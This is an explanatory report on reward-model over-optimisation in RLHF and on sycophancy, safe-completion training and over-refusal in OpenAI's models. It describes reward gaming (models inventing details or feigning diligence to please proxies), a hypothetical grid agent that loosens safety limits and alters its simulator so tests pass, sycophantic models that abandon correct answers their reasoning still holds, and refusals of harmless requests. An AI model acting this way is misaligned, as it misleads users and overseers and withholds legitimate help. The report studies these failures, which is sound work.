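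Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the true score falls. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus such noise, only part of any proxy gain would be real, because of the optimiser's curse, but the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

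The formulas also don't cover a model that deliberately manipulates its judge. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves may not hold for stronger ones.

### Gains that the true judge does not confirm

The true score can also level off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty on models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, and averaged two gold judges. The gold score stopped improving while the proxy score continued to rise. To measure the gap, they put both scores on a common scale and calculated

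unconfirmed share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain).

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, 40% of the proxy gain is unconfirmed. By the end of training, the unconfirmed share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse.

An average can also hide what a model has learned to do. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, along with ordinary factual questions.

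| Model | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen trained on a Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen trained on a Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama trained on a Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Llama trained on a Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, so the models invented more details. Models trained against the Llama proxy explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it, because that proxy rewarded them for seeming diligent. An assessor who tested only for invented facts would prefer the Llama proxy, even though one model trained against it ended up answering almost nothing.

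### How much improvement the data can support

None of these results gives a simple rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model:

- Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
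- Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant.
- The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or which responses future prompts will make relevant.
- The starting model chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average reward is μ.
- The optimised model may move at most K nats from the starting model.

The gain in average true reward can't then exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

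The proof finds one limit from the divergence and another from the data. The divergence limit takes three steps:

1. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under the optimised model is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting model.
2. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the chosen response's true reward and t is any positive number. Rewards under the starting model are normal, so the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
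3. Divide by t and choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The data limit follows a similar path:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to a new prompt.
2. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best relevant response in the data beats μ, or zero if none does.
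3. Z is either zero or one response's lead over μ. So e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × lead) over all the relevant responses in the data, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms gives t × gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the lower one is the ceiling. The proof makes no assumption about label accuracy, so it also covers noisy labels.

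Suppose a developer picks the best of 8,192 responses, which uses about 8 nats. The divergence limit is then √16, or 4σ. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, about 600 of the compared responses are relevant to each prompt, and the data limit is √(2 × ln 601), or 3.6σ. The divergence limit reaches 3.6σ at 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 responses, so going from 1,600 responses to 8,192 cannot raise the ceiling set by the data.

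The answer depends heavily on p, which measures how much the data for one prompt can teach about another.

| Share of responses relevant to a prompt (p) | Data limit | Ceiling for the best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.9σ | 2.9σ |
| 0.001 | 3.6σ | 3.6σ |
| 0.01 | 4.2σ | 4.0σ, set by the divergence |

Nobody has measured p for a real reward model. Real reward models also score responses that appear in no comparison, which is impossible in the simplified model. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the ceiling grows than for calculating where it is.

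Aouad and colleagues also proved that, with well-chosen comparisons, a developer can achieve a gain that grows as fast as the ceiling. That result requires p × √(2M) to be at least 4, but it is only 0.8 in the example, so the developer might not get close to 3.6σ. The ceiling never falls as K increases, so it implies only that extra pressure can be useless. The evidence that extra pressure can do harm comes from experiments such as Gao and colleagues'.

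### Testing the growth with data

If the data are the limiting factor, the best achievable gain should grow roughly as √(log M). Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of them. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation. They used both best-of-N and *tilting*, which reweights the responses to imitate an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

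The table gives R², the share of the variation in the results that each formula accounts for. In the rows with noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the gold judge's real preference.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
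| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Over all ten settings, the R² of √(log M) ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but its evidence against log M is weak. With the smallest proxy, the difference in fit between log M and its square root was not statistically significant in any setting, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better when the labels were exact.

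The two formulas are hard to separate because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The choice of formula matters more for forecasts. Both imply sharply diminishing returns, but if a developer went from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, the further gain would be 74% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 under log M, and 59% under √(log M).

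The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts may gain less. They also found each peak by using the gold judge on the test prompts, and a developer without a gold judge wouldn't know where to stop optimising.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that proxies trained on more data are safer to optimise against. When they picked the best of 64 responses, the unconfirmed share was 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

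### Penalising uncertain rewards

A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, but it is no stronger where the reward model is unreliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Suppose a useless response has a starting probability of e^−100 and a mistaken proxy score of 10,000. A model that gives this response once in 1,000 times raises its average score by 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a response that rare would score about 14, and the same change would raise the average by only 0.014. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have heavy-tailed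 errors, but they warn that future ones may.

Another approach is to lower a response's score when the reward model is unsure about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula for this in June 2026. Suppose the reward of one response is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Here σ is the doubt about a single response, not the spread of rewards across responses.) Imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution downwards but has to pay β for every nat of divergence. A shift of s lowers the reward by s and costs βs²/(2σ²). The worst shift for the developer is s = σ²/β, and the reward including the adversary's payment is then

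score = μ − σ²/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues take β to be the weight that the developer already uses in the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, the deduction equals σ².

| Response | Mean reward | Uncertainty (σ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Response A has the higher mean, but B wins because the reward model's estimate for B is less uncertain. If β were above 1.25, A would win.

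To estimate σ, developers usually train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their scores disagree. With five models, the estimate of σ² has a typical error of about 71%, so the deduction for response A could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.8 instead of 2.25. If the scores are far from normally distributed, the formula can score a response lower than any model in the ensemble did.

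Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but Coste, Anwar and colleagues had already tested a penalty of the same form, with a freely chosen weight, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a gold judge and five proxies, and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in some runs. With best-of-N, the penalty prevented over-optimisation for up to 12,500 responses. With reinforcement learning, it did so only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

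Coste and colleagues' results also cast doubt on using β to set the weight on the variance. With β = 0.01, the formula gives a weight of 50. For best-of-N, which has no KL penalty, they got their best results with a weight of 0.5.

The penalty cannot help when all the reward models make the same mistake, because then they don't disagree. If all five overrate a long, wrong answer, with a mean of 2.0 and a σ of 0.2, it scores 1.96 in the example above and beats both A and B. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found errors of this kind in ensembles trained on human comparisons. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their dialogue data. After optimisation against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length.

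Greater variety among the reward models helps somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from models that differed from the start of training than from models that differed only in the last stage. But variety does not guarantee an improvement. When Wang and colleagues combined proxies from two model families and used the lower of the two scores, independent AI judges preferred the resulting answers over those of the starting model 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a single proxy.

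### Could a flawed objective cause a catastrophe?

Over-optimisation in these experiments produces bad text. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system could do far more damage by pursuing a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be safer because it couldn't carry out such a plan.

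The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the result of acting at random and the result of skilfully pursuing a random objective, which is usually much worse. Under the theorem's conditions, a safe objective needs at least D/q bits, where q is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

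Whether the required amount of data is prohibitive, as Marklund and colleagues claim, depends on D and q. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and pursuing a random objective yields about 0.01. D is then 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the minimum is about 290 kilobytes, much less than an ordinary preference dataset. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, which under their formula would mean that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Nobody has measured D or q for a real system.

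The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise from one response to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement would remain large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The result is best read as a description of how a catastrophe could happen, not as an estimate of its probability.

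They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under mild conditions, even a little information about people's preferences is enough for some objective, at some level of optimisation pressure, to do better than acting at random. The proof doesn't give the right level, so a developer still has to find it by measurement. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as people see what the system does, since their theorem applies only to objectives fixed in advance.

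### What an assessor could request

A final proxy score does not show whether a developer stopped before or after the true score peaked. An assessor could request the scores and divergence at several points during training, along with the optimisation method. A divergence of eight nats is heavy optimisation for best-of-N, but reinforcement learning often goes far beyond it. Most of Coste and colleagues' runs ended below 150 nats.

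The assessor also needs to know how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, how many prompts they covered and how often the people making the comparisons agreed. These figures can't be used to calculate a safe limit on divergence, because the constants in both scaling laws vary between systems. But a developer who doubles the optimisation pressure without collecting more data should have to show that the true score still improved.

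That evidence should come from a held-out judge, which the developer did not use in training and which did not learn from the same comparisons as the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their models with two judges, one trained on the same preference data as the proxies and one that was not, and measured more over-optimisation with the second. An assessor could then calculate the unconfirmed share as Wang and colleagues did, and run separate tests for specific failures such as invented facts.

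Training can also include checks by a better judge. Wang and colleagues had their gold judges score a random share of the responses, and penalised those that the proxy had overrated. They set the penalty so that the share checked multiplied by the penalty stayed constant. With 20% of responses checked, independent AI judges preferred the trained model to the starting model 71% of the time. With 2% checked and much larger penalties, the figure was 67%, about the same as with no checks. A developer with a limited budget for checks should therefore spread it over many responses with mild penalties.

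The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a larger reward model that serves as the gold judge. Even if that held-out model is good, they don't measure the gap between it and what people want. If the two models share a flaw, the experiment won't detect it. Adding random label noise doesn't solve this, because people's mistakes can be systematic. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. It fooled the people rating it, and a gold judge trained on their ratings might have scored it highly too.

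The assessor should therefore also ask for fresh human judgements, from people with enough time and expertise to check the answers. Suppose people compare 1,000 answers from each of two points in training with the starting model's answers, using a different set of prompts for each point. The margin of error on the difference between the two win rates would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 65% to 60%.

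## GPT-4o and GPT-5: helpfulness against honesty and safety

Experiments on over-optimisation use a large model in place of people, but OpenAI had a related problem with real users' ratings in April 2025. Its update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, a fault called *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. For GPT-5, released that August, it trained the model to be less sycophantic and also changed how its models handle dangerous requests.

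### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of each user, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had already admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

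OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

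No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave favourable numbers more weight than a vague doubt and released the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

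### A cost that nobody measured

On the measures that OpenAI was tracking, the new version appeared to dominate the old one. Suppose the old version scored 80 on the offline tests and won 48% of users' side-by-side comparisons, while the new one scored 81 and won 52%. With only these two measures, OpenAI has no reason to keep the old version and no trade-off to consider. But suppose a third measure, the share of mistaken or harmful claims that the model endorses, is 10% for the old version and 30% for the new one. Both versions are then on the trade-off frontier, and OpenAI has to decide how much honesty to give up for popularity.

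The A/B test could not reveal the loss of honesty because it tracked only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. The thumbs ratings were also one of the training signals. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, which will then score well on a test based on the same ratings.

Later experiments suggest that users do reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.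 The second effect is less certain (0.49 points on a seven-point scale, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use that model again, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

An A/B test would therefore have favoured the version that harmed people's judgement. The experiment recorded only participants' intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they apologised later. But the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so its level of sycophancy was realistic.

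OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The second promise matters more, because the next unmeasured problem will probably be something other than sycophancy. An assessor who receives a trade-off frontier should ask who looked for problems it doesn't show, and whether those people could stop a release.

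### Measuring sycophancy

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on what a test counts as sycophancy. Early tests mostly checked whether a model would drop a correct answer, or adopt a wrong one, to agree with the user, and newer models rarely fail them. *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on ethical reasoning, tested recent models on three older sets of questions and found rates of zero in most cases and 6.7% at most. It also used a test based on personal conflicts, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's one-sided framing half the time. That test had only ten prompts, but the contrast suggests that a score of zero on an older test is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

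The *ELEPHANT* test (2025) measures *social sycophancy*, which is excessive protection of the user's self-image. It compares models with people on five behaviours, such as accepting the user's framing of a problem or hedging when the user needs correction. *ELEPHANT* also reports that datasets of human preferences reward these behaviours, so the problem does not depend on thumbs-up ratings.

Cheng and colleagues used a narrower measure, the share of answers that explicitly endorse what the user did or plans to do. Across 11 models, the rate was 49% higher than among people. The models sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the average endorsement rate was 47%, but this leaves out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the act. The typical model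 took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

Counting too much as sycophancy causes a different problem. *FIGS* (2026) objects that three of ELEPHANT's scores penalise ordinary warmth, including any acknowledgement of the user's feelings. It tested deliberately cold replies, which passed ELEPHANT but mostly failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who optimised against those scores might only make the chatbot unfriendly. Warmth and honesty can still conflict. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

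Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for version 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. Both changes were statistically clear but small, and version 3.0 was no better than 2.0.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, GPT-5 is much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, while GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update.

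OpenAI also used a sycophancy score of this kind as a reward in training, so the test results are convincing only if they came from a grader that wasn't used in training. The same applies to the A/B figures, although they come from real conversations. OpenAI's reporting on sycophancy has also varied. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, has no section on it.

That card does show how OpenAI handled another conflict between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the new one, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during online tests, released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. As in 2025, when good A/B results outweighed the experts' doubts, OpenAI gave more weight to the online results. It may have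 been right this time, since the simulations were deliberately difficult, but an assessor would still want to know whether the online tests were large enough to detect a rise in such rare answers.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI taught earlier models, including its reasoning model o3, to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works poorly for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, such as many questions about biology and computer security. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3 fully answered one question about fireworks and refused another that asked for the same information.

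Their new method, *safe-completion* training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines these choices. One grader gives each answer a safety score s, from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for none. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, which can be high either because the answer does what the user asked or because it offers a useful alternative. The reward is

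r = h × s.

Invented scores for one dual-use request show what this encourages.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to give as much help as it safely can. But the minor violation gets slightly more than the general guidance, because the scores are multiplied and enough extra helpfulness can make up for a small loss of safety. If the grader gave the violation a safety score of 0.6 instead of 0.7, its reward would fall to 0.54 and the general guidance would get more. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how steeply the safety score falls for borderline answers.

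OpenAI changed its policy as well as its training. Its old policy was to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so some general answers that were once ruled out now count as safe. A developer can make a model look more helpful at the same level of safety by redefining safety, so it helps to have judges who don't use the developer's definition.

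Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5's reasoning version, differed in many ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and automatic graders scored the answers. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts.

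The researchers also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less harmful, an improvement that a count of unsafe answers would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

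### Maximising helpfulness under a cap on harm

A developer who wants a firmer limit can look for the most helpful model whose average harm stays below a cap. This is *constrained optimisation*. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced it to the training of language models on human feedback. They trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. With d as the cap, the problem, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it, is to

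maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d.

The standard way to solve it is to turn the cap into a price. The developer maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

where λ (lambda) is the *Lagrange multiplier*. At the right value of λ, the solution meets the cap, and λ equals the helpfulness lost for each unit by which the developer tightens it. In other words, λ is the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm at the chosen operating point.

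Suppose a chatbot receives three kinds of borderline request, and can answer each fully or with general guidance. The table shows what full answers would add in total, in invented units.

| Kind of request | Helpfulness gained | Harm added | Gain per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 2 |

If the cap on added harm is 4, the best policy is to answer all of A, which uses 2 units, and half of B, which uses the other 2. The total gain is 60 + 20 = 80. With a cap of 3, the chatbot could answer only a quarter of B, and the gain would drop to 70. The last unit of allowed harm therefore adds 10 units of helpfulness, so λ = 10. With a cap of 1, λ would be 30, because tightening the cap further would mean fewer full answers to A. With a cap of 16 or more, the chatbot could answer everything, and λ would be zero.

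A developer doesn't know λ in advance, so training has to find it. If λ starts at 1, full answers to all three kinds are worth the penalty. The harm is then 16, which is above the cap of 4, so the algorithm raises λ. At λ = 12, only A is worth answering and the harm is 2, so the algorithm lowers λ. λ settles near 10.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Between rounds they collected new human labels and, from the second round, new prompts that had exposed weaknesses. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Labellers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they had to give a single overall preference (62%).

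The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one. The example suggests one reason. In it, when λ is fixed at exactly 10, answering all of B and answering none of it are equally good, so the harm could be anywhere from 2 to 6. But they tested no values between 2 and 5, so a better fixed value may exist.

A cap on the average cost does not limit the worst cases. Safe RLHF gives safe answers negative costs, so they can offset dangerous ones. If 99 answers cost −1 each and one costs 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a cap of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted to rule out every harmful answer, but settled for capping the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee more. Even the average may exceed the cap once the model is in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*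 (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the cap, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability. Any such guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it depends on how accurately that model scores harm.

The same mathematics works for other harms. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains the reward model itself, capping the differences between demographic groups. In a test on US employment data, this reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 percentage points to 0.7 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

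### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, just as a medical test that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity. Developers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The test prompts are often harmless questions that look dangerous, since a model is unlikely to refuse plainly harmless ones. OpenAI has used one automatic measure of whether the model avoided unsafe output and another of whether it complied with a benign request.

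Even a low over-refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses all of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It refuses about 50 harmless requests, which make up 83% of its refusals.

A change in a safety score is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. The August 2026 system card reports that the main GPT-5.6 model gave acceptable answers to 76.5% of difficult prompts about gore, down from 82.7% for its predecessor, and to 91.4% of those about sexual content, down from 97.0%. The new model may refuse fewer legitimate requests from novelists and doctors, in which case OpenAI traded some safety for helpfulness, or it may be less safe without being more helpful. Readers can't tell which, because the card has no section on over-refusal. The scores also don't measure how often unacceptable answers occur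 in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated the ordinary rate separately by having the new model rewrite the last answer in a sample of real conversations.

A test that records only compliance or refusal also works poorly for models given safe-completion training, because many of their answers are partial. A model could also answer harmless questions but add too many warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add excessive or judgemental caveats.

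### Did the frontier move?

A new training method may improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, or it may only make the model stricter or more lenient. Suppose an old model handles 87% of harmful requests safely and answers 80% of harmless ones, and a new model scores 92% and 70%. These scores alone don't show which has happened. To find out, the developer needs to train a stricter version of the old model. If that version also scores 92% and 70%, the new method has only moved the model along the same frontier. If it scores 92% and 60%, the new method has improved the frontier.

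In the controlled pair, human reviewers rated the safe-completion model higher than the refusal-trained model on both safety and helpfulness. The 3-point difference in safety is probably real, because the margin of error with 2,000 prompts is about 2 points. These results suggest that the frontier moved. But Yuan and colleagues report only one refusal-trained model in the controlled comparison, at one level of strictness, and a better-tuned one might have come closer to the safe-completion model.

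Their automatic helpfulness scores are weaker evidence, because they average only over answers that the grader considered safe. If a model's most helpful answers are also its unsafe ones, excluding them lowers its average. The largest gain, more than 1 point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with good suggestions can get 3. That gain comes largely from better refusals, which don't require the model to answer anything it used to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only to make refusals more constructive, without changing which prompts the model refuses. Safe-completion training brought only a small gain on benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up.

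Comparing o3 with GPT-5 can't isolate the method's effect, because GPT-5 is also more capable. GPT-5's fast version was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit behaviour but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the latter failures low in severity.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was a "Pareto improvement" over the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, handling harmful requests more safely while also being more helpful on legitimate ones. If both differences are larger than the error, Astra dominates its predecessors on these two measures. But one result per model would not show how an older model would perform if it were made more or less strict.

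OpenAI could now provide some of the missing data with fairly little effort. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as high-risk. Running the same tests with and without that setting would give two operating points for one model, and therefore an exchange rate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, which adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model writes. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer could use it to trace a whole curve without retraining.

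### OpenAI's graders and outside tests

OpenAI wrote the safety policy, chose the prompts and built the automatic graders. It also trained its models with rewards based on the same policy. Rising scores on both axes may therefore show only that the models have learned to satisfy OpenAI's graders. The human reviewers used their own judgement and reached similar conclusions, which partly addresses this concern, but OpenAI recruited them and supplied the prompts.

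In *SPINE*, outside researchers Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later models for sycophancy. A language model played a stubborn but mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. The conversations started from 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The chatbot "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim without qualification. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in collapse.

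| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

OpenAI's model had the lowest rates, which fits the company's claim to have made progress, but SPINE did not include GPT-4o and so can't measure the improvement. After 25 turns, the OpenAI model's rates were lower than Claude's by 9 points on false facts and 1 point on stereotypes, which are small differences for samples of 100. The false-fact rates also include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model never gave the correct answer.

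The 65% rate and the near-zero scores in GPT-5's system card come from tests that measure different things. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so SPINE is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of ordinary behaviour. It does show that short tests can miss most of the failures. For models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In those cases the model gave the user a different answer, which is a failure of honesty more than of knowledge.

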